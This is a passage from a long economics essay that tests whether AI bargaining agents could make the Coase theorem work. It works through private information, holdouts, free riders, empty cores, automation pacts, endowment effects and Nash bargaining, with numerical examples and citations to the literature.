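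People's dislike of risk may make efficient bargaining easier. The theorem assumes that an extra pound matters equally to someone however much they already have. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. They find this possible under realistic assumptions, even when each side knows much that the other does not. This seriously qualifies the theorem, but it depends on the principals' attitudes to money, which stay the same when an agent bargains for them.

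### More buyers and sellers

Competition is a more promising remedy. When many people buy and sell the same thing, one person's offer rarely changes the price, so traders gain little by shading their offers. Ausubel and colleagues report that with m buyers and m sellers, shading shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m and the resulting loss in proportion to 1/m². *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) cites an earlier result that six traders on each side can secure 99.31% of the possible gain when valuations are uniformly distributed.

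AI agents could help a lot here by searching widely and bringing more traders together. This would work well for holiday flats or delivery slots, which have close substitutes. But only the factory next door can sell the neighbour relief from its smoke. Many conflicts that Krier wants agents to settle are local in this way. Where a deal needs everyone's consent, adding people can make bargaining harder, since each may hold out.

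### Sharing the right

Changing who owns what before the bargaining starts can sometimes reduce the obstacle. Cramton and colleagues studied co-owners who want one of them to buy out the others. Suppose two siblings inherit equal shares of a farm, and neither knows whether they will end up buying or selling. Overstating the farm's value would help a seller but hurt a buyer, so both have less reason to exaggerate.

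For two owners whose values are uniform and independent, Cramton and colleagues found that bargaining can meet all four conditions if neither owns more than about 79%. With equal shares, a simple auction is enough. The higher bidder gets the whole farm and pays the other sibling the difference between their bids. If values range from 0 to 1, a sibling who values the farm at v does best to bid v²/2.

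If one sibling values the farm at 800 and the other at 400, they bid 320 and 80. The first pays 240 and gets the whole farm, which leaves her with a net value of 560, compared with 400 for her original half. The second receives 240 for a half that was worth 200 to him. Not every sale turns out this well for both, but before learning the other's bid, each expects to gain. But if one person owns everything at the start, no rules can meet all four conditions, however many potential buyers there are.

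This undermines part of the Coase theorem. Segal and Whinston argue that with private information, who starts with the right can affect whether the parties reach an efficient deal, as well as who pays. They also examine liability rules, under which the factory may emit smoke if it pays a set amount in damages. If the damages equal the average harm of 500, the owner will fit the filter whenever it costs less than 500, even without negotiation. By Segal and Whinston's formula, the subsidy needed for fully efficient bargaining then falls from 167 to 42. But if the damages were set close to 0 or 1,000, the best unsubsidised bargaining would do worse than if one side simply had the right.

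AI agents could make shared rights more practical, for example by tracking a right to clean air on alternate days, but the law would have to create those rights. Moldovanu explains in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* that sharing also works less well when one owner knows something that affects what the property is worth to the other. For example, a factory owner may know how toxic the smoke is when the neighbour does not.

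### Proving what you know

If a party could prove its true figure, lying would be impossible and the theorem would no longer apply. For example, the owner might show the neighbour an invoice for the filter. An owner with an unusually high cost would gladly do this, since it justifies a high price. Anyone who then refused to show an invoice would seem to have a lower cost, which gives owners with slightly lower costs a reason to show theirs too. In some models this continues until everyone has disclosed their private information.

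But disclosure can leave a party worse off. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines settings in which whoever learns the other side's private information can use it to take all the gains. A neighbour who sees from the invoice that the filter costs 300 can offer 301 and refuse to go higher. The filter will be installed whenever its benefits exceed its cost, but the owner gets almost nothing and would rather have kept the invoice private.

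Evidence may also reveal more than the deal requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries disputing territory. One could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country refuses the inspection and the war goes ahead.

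DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side commits to a computer program that can read the other side's program. The program discloses its side's information and carries out the agreed deal only if the other program will do the same. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes the other side. In the filter case, refusing to trade might be punishment enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each party does at least as well as it would if the others punished it.

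Two such programs could wait for each other forever, each trying to predict what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having both programs occasionally cooperate without checking, at moments set by a shared random signal. A program's code might also reveal the private information before the other side has disclosed anything. To prevent this, they suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other but can send out only what both programs have agreed to disclose.

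AI agents suit this escape best, because people can't open their minds to inspection. But DiGiovanni and Clifton said that no AI system of the time had the necessary transparency or power to commit itself. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may not be compatible. The proof also shows only that efficient equilibria exist. The agents would still have to agree on one, and any price between 300 and 600 would be efficient.

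Disclosure is most useful when the hidden information is a fact about the thing for sale. Suppose the owner is selling a used filter whose condition only he or she knows. Its value to the owner is somewhere between 0 and 1,000, with every value equally likely, and it is always worth 50% more to the neighbour. At a price of 400, only owners who value their filters below 400 will sell. Those filters are worth an average of 200 to their owners and 300 to the neighbour, so she would lose by paying 400. She would also lose on average at any other price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no bargaining rule can produce any trade in this case, even though every sale would create value. A reliable test of the filter, which agents could arrange and check cheaply, would solve the problem.

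The harm that smoke does to a particular person is much harder to prove. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the private information belongs to the player that discloses it, but an AI agent has only what its principal has told it or what it has worked out about her. If the neighbour tells her agent that the smoke costs her 400 when it costs her 600, inspecting the agent will only confirm the 400. She shaded her offer when she instructed the agent, just as she would have if she had bargained in person. The zero-knowledge proofs that Krier proposes have the same limitation, since they can show that a recorded number meets some condition but not that the number is true.

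An agent that had learned the neighbour's preferences by observing her for years would be harder to fool. But if the factory's agent could require it to disclose what it knew, she would have good reason to choose an agent that knew less about her.

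## The objection from holdouts and free riders

A buyer and a seller who don't know each other's reservation prices lose some of the gains from trade, but the best rules still secured 84% of those gains in the filter example. Deals that need many people's consent can do far worse. Anyone the deal would pay can hold out, delaying or overstating her price to get a larger share, and anyone it would charge can try to free ride, hoping that the others will pay.

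### Ten homeowners

Suppose a developer would gain £600,000 by building on a street where ten people own their homes. Moving would cost each owner between £0 and £100,000, with every amount equally likely. The costs are independent, and each owner knows only her own. The ten costs total £500,000 on average and less than £600,000 about 86% of the time, so the deal is usually worth making.

The developer can offer each owner at most 0.6. An owner accepts if moving would cost her less than that, which has a probability of 0.6. The chance that all ten accept is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

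A mediator could try paying the owners to report their costs honestly, as in the two-party case. The mediator asks the owners for their costs, approves the deal if the total is below 6, and pays each owner the highest cost she could have reported without stopping the deal. Suppose each of the ten owners has a cost of 0.5. For any one owner, the other nine report a total of 4.5, so she could have reported 1, the highest possible cost, and the deal would still have gone ahead. The mediator must therefore pay each owner 1, for a total of 10, but the developer has only 6.

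The mediator would need an average subsidy of about 3 across the owners' possible costs, nearly three times the deal's average gain. No other efficient, voluntary and incentive-compatible rule has a smaller average subsidy. Without a subsidy, the best rule approves the deal only when the costs total less than about 3.3, and it secures about a tenth of the available gain.

The problem gets worse as the street gets longer, even if the developer's gain stays at 0.6 per home:

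| Owners | Chance the deal is worth making | Chance all accept 0.6 | Chance of a deal under the best unsubsidised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 36% | 41% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 15% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.004% | 0.2% |

### Why numbers make honesty harder

Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, analysed this problem for a factory that must compensate every resident before it can operate. As the number of residents grows, their exaggerated claims exceed what the factory can pay and still make a profit. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a more general result about yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. If people's values are private and independent, under very mild conditions the chance that the group says yes goes to zero as it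 grows, even when yes is the efficient decision.

This is because one owner's exaggeration has less effect on whether the deal happens as the number of owners grows. Suppose an owner whose cost is 0.5 claims 1, and assume for now that the others are honest and the deal goes ahead whenever the claims total less than the developer's gain. With ten owners and a gain of 6, her exaggeration prevents the deal about 16% of the time. With 100 owners and a gain of 60, it does so less than once in a thousand times. She can then claim double her cost with almost no risk of losing the deal, and so can every other owner.

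If the factory has the right to emit, residents must pay it to stop. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that each resident then has the opposite incentive, to understate the harm and so pay less. In a large town, one small contribution hardly affects whether the residents raise enough, so eventually they all understate the harm and the factory keeps emitting.

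Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everyone knows that the deal is worthwhile and the chance of it happening still goes to zero. Two parties who both know they should trade can often agree on a fixed price, but that may not work with many owners. Suppose everyone knows that moving would cost five of the ten owners 1 each and the other five nothing, but not which owners are which. The total cost is certainly 5, but the lowest price sure to satisfy every owner is 1 each, or 10 in total.

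These results assume that people's costs are independent. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, studied residents whose costs are correlated and found a similar constraint when residents can be paid but not charged. Using bets to check one resident's report against another's would require charging the losers.

Neeman proposes dividing the right. The factory may run at up to, say, half its capacity, and any resident can refuse anything above that. Like the siblings who shared a farm, a resident then doesn't know whether exaggerating will help or hurt her. With a suitable division, voluntary bargaining can be efficient. Where it can't be, Neeman would have an arbitrator impose the decision, and he shows that a small degree of coercion is enough. However, some rights can't be divided this way, such as a homeowner's right to stay in her house.

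AI agents could help more by learning people's costs than by talking faster. If everyone knew that each owner's cost lay between 0.45 and 0.55, the developer could offer each owner 0.55 and be sure of a deal for 5.5 in total. But the developer can afford only 0.1 per home above the average cost, so the problem would return if the uncertainty about each owner's cost were much larger than that.

### Testing the bargaining club

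Krier's bargaining club combines the owners' private minimum prices into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every owner receives the same clearing price. When all ten owners have to agree, that price must be at least the highest minimum any owner entered.

An owner whose number is below the highest loses nothing by being honest, because someone else's number sets the price. But the owner with the highest number sets the price herself. If her true minimum is 0.5, an honest entry earns her 0.5, which is no better for her than staying. If she enters 0.58, the club asks for 5.8, the developer still accepts, and all ten owners receive 0.58.

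An owner doesn't have to know whether her number is the highest, because it affects the price only if it is. If the owners know that the developer can pay 6, anyone with a cost below 0.6 does best to enter 0.6. An owner with a higher cost will still refuse, so the chance of a deal is the same 0.6% as with a simple offer.

Krier points out that padding might prevent a deal. This risk discourages padding when the owners don't know the developer's limit, but it doesn't make honesty the best choice. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 per home. An owner who needs 0.5 then chooses her number b to maximise (b − 0.5)(1 − b), which gives b = 0.75. If hers is the highest number, her padding cuts the chance of a deal from 50% to 25%.

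The club could instead ask for the sum of the ten minimums, which would be 5 on an average street. But splitting the 5 equally would leave owners with costs above 0.5 worse off, and paying each owner the minimum she entered would give all of them a reason to overstate it.

Sellers do benefit from honesty when none of them can set her own price. If the developer needed only five of the ten homes, the club could sell the five with the lowest minimums and pay each seller the sixth-lowest minimum. A seller who overstated her minimum could lose the sale but could never raise her payment. AI agents might make such arrangements more common by finding a developer several possible sites. In Krier's example, however, the developer needs every homeowner in one neighbourhood to agree.

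### Testing the option fee

Krier expects that some owners will name absurd prices even so. He would charge them an "option fee", paid regularly as a percentage of whatever price they claim. This resembles a Harberger tax, under which owners state a price for their property, pay tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that price.

Such a tax produces honest prices only when its rate equals the chance of a sale at the owner's true price. Suppose an owner values her home at £400,000, and there is a 5% chance each year that somebody will pay about that much for it. If she states a price £10,000 higher, she can expect to gain about 5% of that, or £500. She may miss a sale at £400,000, but she loses nothing by that because she values the home as much as the money. At a tax rate of 1%, the higher price costs her only £100 in tax, so she overstates. At 10% it would cost her £1,000, and she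 does better to state a price below £400,000.

To see this in general, let v be the home's value to her, p the price she states, s(p) the chance of a sale at that price and t the tax rate. She chooses p to maximise

s(p)p + (1 − s(p))v − tp.

At p = v, raising the price changes this total at the rate s(v) − t, which is zero only if t = s(v).

No single tax rate can make all the owners on a street state their true values if those values differ. Suppose again that the most a developer will pay for a home is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An owner who values her home at 0.5 will be honest if the rate is 50%, but one who values hers at 0.8 needs a rate of 20%. At 50% she would state 0.65 and might have to sell for less than the home is worth to her. An agent can't calculate the right rate for each owner, because it depends on how much she values her home, which is what the tax is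 supposed to reveal. With ten owners, each one's chance of a sale also depends on the prices the other nine state.

The fee can also penalize people for stating their true price. Someone who wouldn't leave her home for less than ten times its market price would pay ten times the usual tax to stay there.

Krier also proposes that any coalition that vetoes a project should reimburse the people who lose by the veto. If nine owners have total costs of 4, and they and the developer would together gain 2 before counting the tenth owner's cost, she would have to pay them 2 to refuse. If everyone knew the true losses, people would veto only projects that did more harm than good. But anyone who expects reimbursement has a reason to exaggerate their loss, so hidden information is still a problem, now among the people claiming reimbursement. The rule also makes the tenth owner pay for a right to refuse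 that she already had.

### Letting a majority decide

The simplest way to prevent holdouts is to stop requiring everyone's consent. Suppose the developer offers each owner 0.6, and all ten must sell if at least six accept. The chance of a deal is then 63%, compared with 0.6% if all ten had to accept.

In 99% of these deals, the vote forces at least one owner to sell at a price she would have refused. On average it forces three, who each lose about 0.2. If the rule required eight acceptances, it would force fewer than two on average, but the chance of a deal would fall to 17%.

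A vote also ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Six owners with costs of 0.5 could outvote four with costs of 1, and the deal would go ahead even though the owners' costs totaled 7 and the developer gained only 6. Krier would use equal votes to protect community values from rich bidders. Equal votes can do that, but they don't guarantee an efficient result.

Still, the owners might well endorse majority rule in advance. Before an owner learns what moving would cost her, she can expect to gain about 0.09 from majority consent and about 0.002 from unanimous consent, so she would be sensible to choose the majority rule. It is harder to say whether an owner who then loses her home should count as having accepted the outcome, and people who think nobody should have to sell would say she hasn't. An AI agent could tell her what she was agreeing to and cast her vote, but the deal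 would succeed because the law allowed the majority to override her.

### Free riders

When the people affected by a deal have to pay for it, they may stay out of it. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that in a voluntary bargain, people first decide separately whether to take part, and the participants then bargain efficiently among themselves.

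Suppose ten households each suffer 70 in harm from smoke that the law permits, and a filter that would stop it costs 300. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 30 and be 40 better off. But a household that stayed out would save its 30, because the other nine would still buy the filter. Others have the same reason to leave until only five remain. If one of those five left, the other four would suffer only 280 in total and wouldn't spend 300 to stop it. So the five stay, and each pays 60 and ends up 10 better off, while the households that left end up 70 better off without paying anything.

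This outcome is efficient because the filter is installed, though the five households that pay may resent it. But every household would rather be one of the five that don't pay. If they can't agree on who will pay, and each joins with the same probability, each is indifferent between joining and staying out when that probability is about 15%. At that probability, five or more join only about 1% of the time.

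Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and showed that even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient one. In Krier's example, 10,000 residents in a coalition each stand to lose £300 from a factory's extra emissions. Suppose the factory has the right to emit, and the residents must pay it just under £1.5 million to hold back. The payment is worthwhile only if at least 5,000 residents share it, and if exactly 5,000 do, each gains less than 6p, so an effort worth 6p would put them off.

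AI agents might reduce the cost of joining to even less than 6p, so cheap bargaining does help here. But each resident would still prefer to be one of the 5,000 who don't pay, and a loyal agent would help her avoid paying.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) discusses two objections to this argument. The first is that the Coase theorem requires well-defined property rights, and one could say that clean air lacks them because nobody can exclude a household from it. The second is that the model also has efficient outcomes, and it isn't clear why people would fail to coordinate on one. The paper answers both with an example in which the owner can exclude others and no stable outcome is efficient.

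Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a basic one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Buying the good cable together is best, with a total gain of 16, or 8 each. But suppose one family refuses to negotiate until the other has installed a cable, and the two then split equally the value the refusing family gets from access. The family that buys alone gains 4 from the good cable (24 − 32 + 12) and 5 from the basic one (20 − 25 + 10), so it buys the basic cable. The family that refused gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have gained from cooperating.

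The loss is small, 1 out of 16, but it occurs even though bargaining is free and both families have full information. The example depends on a family being able to ignore all offers and make none of its own until the cable is built. Ellingsen and Paltseva think the power to ignore offers should be uncontroversial but find the rest more debatable. People find it hard to ignore a neighbour's generous offer, but someone could easily set up an AI agent to do so.

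People in experiments free-ride less than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory test of Dixit and Olson's game. The results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. The design of the agreement also matters. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition that required its members to do whatever was best for the members as a whole, and asking less of members didn't attract more. But when each member could suggest a minimum contribution and the lowest suggestion bound everyone, both membership and contributions rose substantially. An agent platform could easily copy this rule, though agents that pursue their principals' interests more single-mindedly than people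 do might respond differently.

### Deals that a better offer can break

So far, the difficulty has been getting everyone into a deal. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued in 1981 that even with complete information and no transaction costs, a deal among three parties may also fail because two of them can always do better without the third.

Their example has two polluting factories, A and B, and a laundry, C, that suffers from their smoke. The factories are not liable for the harm. The firms' profits depend on who cooperates:

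| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close and for the laundry to pay them out of the $40,000. Suppose A gets $4,750, B gets $9,750 and C gets $25,500. B and C then have $35,250 between them, but could have $36,000 by making a deal that leaves out A. If they do that, A falls back to $3,000 and can offer B a better deal that leaves out C, and so on.

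No other division of the $40,000 would stop this. To keep any pair from breaking away, A and B together must get at least $15,000, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need at least $41,000. In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on, and here it is empty. If the factories were liable for the laundry's losses, they would close and the problem would not arise, so the law here affects both who pays and whether the outcome is efficient.

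Coase replied in an article also titled *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*. He accepted the arithmetic and calculated the result if the firms kept making and breaking two-party deals, splitting the gain equally each time. Over time A would average about $4,333, B $9,333 and C $25,333. All three would do better under the original division of the $40,000, so they would agree to penalties that made it permanent. For example, a factory would pay $10,000 if it reopened, and the laundry would pay $20,000 if it made a side deal with one factory.

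This is a good reply as long as somebody can enforce the penalties. Ellingsen and Paltseva add that an empty core means only that the theory makes no prediction, not that it predicts failure. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, argue that concern for reputation can also support Coase's position. When Aivazian, Callen and their colleagues later tested the problem in the laboratory with people, inefficient agreements and repeated switching were more common when the core was empty, especially if rights were poorly defined.

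AI agents could make this cycle worse if they can cancel and replace contracts freely, because they will run through it faster than people could. But they could stop it at the first good deal if they can sign contracts with penalties that bind them.

### A pact among firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* applies the many-party problem to automation. In its model, identical firms sell to a market whose customers include their own workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wage savings. The worker then spends less, and all the firms share the lost sales.

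Suppose there are ten firms, a worker costs 100, and AI does the same job for 30, a saving of 70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the firms' products. Replacing one worker costs the industry 35 in sales, but only 3.5 of that falls on the firm responsible. Installing AI adds a further cost, which rises steadily from 0 for the first job to 100 for the last because each job is harder to automate than the one before. A firm acting alone automates until this cost reaches 66.5, the saving of 70 minus its own 3.5 in lost sales, so it replaces 66.5% of its workers. If the firms acted together, they would count the full loss of 35 and stop at 35%.

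Suppose every worker now has an AI agent that bargains for severance pay, and each displaced worker gets 20. The firm's saving falls to 50. The worker spends half of the severance, so the lost sales fall to 25. The firm now automates 47.5% of its jobs, while the firms would choose 25% if they decided together. The gap narrows from 31.5 percentage points to 22.5, and it would close only if severance replaced all the lost income.

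More skilful agents could not fix this, because rival firms bear nine-tenths of the lost sales. Those firms' workers can't bargain over the loss either, because in the model a worker who keeps her job earns as much as before and so has nothing to claim.

The firms themselves do have a reason to bargain with one another. By limiting automation to 35%, they would all earn more. But each would earn still more by breaking the agreement:

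| What the ten firms do | Gain per job, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| All keep to 35% | 6.1 each |
| Nine keep to 35% and one automates 66.5% | 11.1 for the one, 5.0 for each of the others |
| All automate 66.5% | 1.2 each |

A firm does best by automating 66.5% of its jobs whatever the others do, even if negotiation is free. A pact that only some firms join is also weaker than one they all join. Five firms acting together would take only half of the lost sales into account, so they would automate 52.5% of their jobs.

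*The AI Layoff Trap* argues that the firms can't solve this with a binding contract, since they can't verify how far their rivals have automated. It adds that automation is hard to reverse, which makes later punishment less useful. But it also expects a tax authority to measure automation reasonably well from payroll records and audits. If the firms opened the same records to a shared auditor, perhaps an AI agent, they might be able to write an enforceable contract.

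They would then face Dixit and Olson's problem. If nine firms signed, they would limit themselves to 38.5%, and the firm that stayed out would gain 10.0 per job, compared with 6.1 if it signed. The nine could threaten to abandon the pact unless the tenth joined, and the tenth would gain only 1.2 if they did abandon it. This threat is hard to believe, because a pact of nine would still earn each member 5.1. If the nine could bind themselves to carry out the threat, the tenth firm would want to sign, but every firm would then have a veto and could demand payment for its signature.

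*The AI Layoff Trap* recommends a tax instead, which would not need the firms' consent. In this example, a firm would pay 31.5 for each job it automated, equal to the harm to its rivals. The case for the tax depends on displaced workers losing income. If they soon found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, there would be no excess automation to correct, and if the new jobs paid better, the firms would automate too little. The model is also deliberately simple, with one industry and one period. It identifies a danger that could arise if layoffs outpace new jobs, but does not show that this is already happening.

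## The objection from starting rights and wealth

Private information, holdouts and free riders can all prevent deals that would benefit everyone involved. But even when nothing prevents such a deal, people may have reason to reject the result, because what they can get by bargaining depends on what they started with.

Suppose emitting smoke is worth 1,000 to a factory owner, and no filter can remove it. A poor resident next door would want at least 1,500 to put up with the smoke, but she can pay no more than 200 to stop it. Both sides know all this, and bargaining through their agents costs nothing.

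| Starting right | Highest possible offer | Least the other side would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner may emit | 200, from the resident | 1,000 | Smoke |
| The resident may forbid smoke | 1,000, from the owner | 1,500 | Clean air |

The two sides make no deal under either law, because no deal would benefit both. The resident can't pay the owner enough to stop the smoke where the law allows it, and the owner can't pay her enough to accept smoke where the law forbids it. Both outcomes are therefore Pareto efficient, and the law alone determines which one happens.

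Adding up the money doesn't show which law is better, because the smoke creates a net gain of 800 if we count what the resident would pay to stop it, but a net loss of 500 if we count what she would accept to put up with it.

Coase led his readers to expect otherwise. Schlag notes in the *Iowa Law Review* that Coase came closest to stating the theorem when he wrote that the "ultimate result" is "independent of the legal position" if pricing costs nothing. But Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser were running businesses. A trampled crop costs the farmer the same whether he pays to prevent the damage or asks for compensation, and if he is short of cash, he can borrow against the crop he would save. Clean air brings the resident no income, so she can't borrow against it.

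### Paying and accepting

A person's willingness to pay is the most she would pay to gain something, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take to give it up. The resident's two figures can be this far apart without being inconsistent. Suppose she has about 230 to spend and would put up with the smoke only if she had 7.5 times as much, which means receiving another 1,500. By the same ratio, she would pay up to 200 for clean air, leaving her with about 30, or 1/7.5 of what she had.

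With ten times the money and the same dislike of smoke, she would pay up to 2,000 for clean air and ask for 15,000 to accept smoke. The air would then be clean under either law, because she could outbid the factory. Lü cites a proof by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that such wealth effects must be absent for bargaining to lead to the same use of a resource regardless of who starts with the right to it.

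Wealth effects are small when the stakes are small. On the same assumptions, someone with 20,000 to spend who would pay up to 200 for clean air would need at least 202 to give it up. So wealth effects hardly matter for Krier's 2p truck fee, but they can determine what happens to someone's home or health.

Yet people often demand far more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, even when little money is at stake. This is called the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let them trade. If owning a mug did not affect how much a student valued it, about 11 mugs should have changed hands. Only about a fifth of that number did, because the typical owner wanted more than twice what the typical buyer would pay, and the gap did not narrow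 over four rounds. The same students had just traded tokens that they could cash in for fixed sums, and those markets worked almost exactly as predicted, so the trading rules probably did not cause the shortfall in mug trades.

Kahneman and colleagues also tested bargaining directly, with 35 pairs of students. One student in each pair had a ticket worth $3 to her and $5 to her partner, and 29 pairs agreed on a sale. The pairs could also bargain over a chocolate bar that the partner had won in a simple game. Winners were no more likely than losers to be fond of chocolate, so about half the bars should have changed hands, but only seven did.

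Another of their experiments separated the effect of ownership from the effect of wealth. Some students owned a mug and could sell it, some could buy one, and some could choose between a mug and money. The typical seller valued the mug at $7.00, the typical chooser at $3.50 and the typical buyer at $2.00. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, to go home with a mug or with money, so a difference in wealth can't explain why the sellers wanted twice as much.

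Some economists doubt that the effect reflects preferences. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect"*, suspected that participants misunderstood how the experiments set prices. When they used procedures designed to prevent such misunderstandings, the gap for mugs disappeared. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to repeat this with extensive training, but the gap persisted even among participants who had made no obvious mistakes during practice. Another paper, subtitled *A reassessment*, reproduced the result for mugs, but the gap remained for lotteries under the same procedures. In a 2011 reply, Plott and Zeiler maintained that experimenters can make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear by changing their procedures.

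Goods like clean air matter more for Coasean bargaining than goods like mugs. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found that the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is larger for public and non-market goods than for ordinary private ones. The gap is smaller when people have experience of valuing the good in real markets, but almost nobody has experience of selling clean air.

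### Should an agent correct the gap?

Krier leaves open whether agents should "debias" people or represent them as they are. Suppose a resident would have paid only 40 for the right to quiet evenings but, now that she has it, wants 90 to give it up. If a builder offers 60, an agent that debiased her by valuing the right at 40 would sell, while one that represented her as she is would refuse.

If she wants 90 only because she is afraid of being cheated, she might welcome the correction. Some psychologists think buyers and sellers are mostly trying to avoid a bad deal by market standards, and an agent that knows the usual price could reassure her. But Kahneman and colleagues deny that the gap is a mistake that experience or training would remove. If losing the quiet would feel worse to her than never having had it, selling for 60 would leave her worse off.

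An agent would also need to know what causes the gap. If it treated the poor resident's lack of money as a bias and lowered her figure from 1,500 to 200, the factory owner could buy her clean air for 201. To check the cause, the agent could put her in the position of the choosers in the mug experiment, by asking her to imagine that she has neither clean air nor compensation and can receive one or the other. If her poverty explains the gap, she will still choose clean air over any sum below 1,500, but her figure should be lower if ownership explains it.

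Even if the agent knows what a user would pay for something, it may know little about what she would want for giving it up. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults about lotteries, with real incentives, and found that the two amounts were at best weakly correlated.

On its own, a model may neither correct the gap nor represent it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that a small open model, Qwen3-4B, had a reversed endowment effect: it would sell an object for less than it would pay to buy it. They suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to favour "fair" prices over their own interests. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models, all now old, to decide whether a user should wait an extra hour in return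 for a refund. The smallest refund each model would usually accept ranged from €0.20 to about €11. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that valuations of hotel rooms also varied between models, and shifted with the information the models had about the user. So a resident who hasn't told her agent what quiet is worth to her may end up selling it at a price that depends on which model she uses.

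American agency law offers a reasonable default. It requires an agent to be loyal and candid and to stay within the authority its principal gave it. The resident's agent may therefore point out to her that she would have paid only 40 for her quiet, but it may not sell for 60 without her permission. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that negotiate on a user's behalf, starts from this law and separates what an agent may accept alone from what it must ask about. The resident could let her agent accept anything above 90 and require it to ask her about offers between 40 and 90. Answering would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save her, so this arrangement makes more sense for negotiating over quiet evenings than over passing trucks.

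### How fallbacks set the price

When a deal is possible, the starting positions also affect who gains most from it. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash showed that only one division meets four general conditions. The division must be efficient and must treat parties in identical positions identically. It must not depend on the scale used to measure each party's satisfaction, or change when the parties lose an option they would not have chosen anyway. The division that meets these conditions maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal.

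Suppose two parties have 100 to divide and care only about money. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product x(100 − x) is largest when each gets 50. If one of them would get 40 anyway, its share x maximises

(x − 40)(100 − x),

which gives 70 for that party and 30 for the other. Both are 30 better off than without the deal, so the difference in their shares comes entirely from the fallback. Each extra 10 in one party's fallback raises its share by 5.

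Two equally skilful agents might well settle on 70 and 30, but whether the party with 30 should be content depends on why the other party could get 40 without a deal. If another buyer had offered 40, she may have no complaint. If the 40 came from a legal right to pollute that she thinks nobody should have, she has reason to object to the split even though the deal makes her better off.

Poverty can reduce a person's share even when the fallbacks are equal. Suppose a company and a person with savings of £10 have £100 to divide, and neither gets anything without a deal. The company values every pound equally, but the person, like the resident in the factory example, cares about the proportion by which her money grows. Nash's solution gives her about £34, because the first few pounds matter so much to her that she has more to lose if the talks fail. An agent that concealed how badly she needed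 the money might get her more.

### Things that people may not want to price

Some people object to putting a price on certain things, however fairly the parties divide the gains. The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), distinguishes two objections to markets. The fairness objection is that people may sell something only because they are poor. The corruption objection is that buying and selling can damage the thing sold. Making everyone equally rich would answer the first objection but not the second.

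In Krier's essay, a billionaire wants to close a public beach for a private party, and his agent must make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. Krier presents this as a gain in accountability, since people would at least see what the billionaire was doing and receive something for it. Suppose every visitor accepts £50. A poor family may have agreed because it needed the money, which raises Sandel's worry about fairness. But part of the value of a public beach is that rich and poor people use it on the same terms, and this would be lost even if none of the visitors needed the money.

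In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Debra Satz, another philosopher, judges each market by whether the people trading are desperate or poorly informed, and whether the trade seriously harms them or their standing as equals in society. A good AI agent could keep its principal well informed, but the principal might still be desperate.

Offering money can make people less willing to agree. In the 1990s, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the researchers added an offer of compensation. One explanation is that some people would accept the site as a civic duty but not for money. Similarly, neighbours who now tolerate each other's noise out of goodwill might become less tolerant once their agents started charging for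 it.

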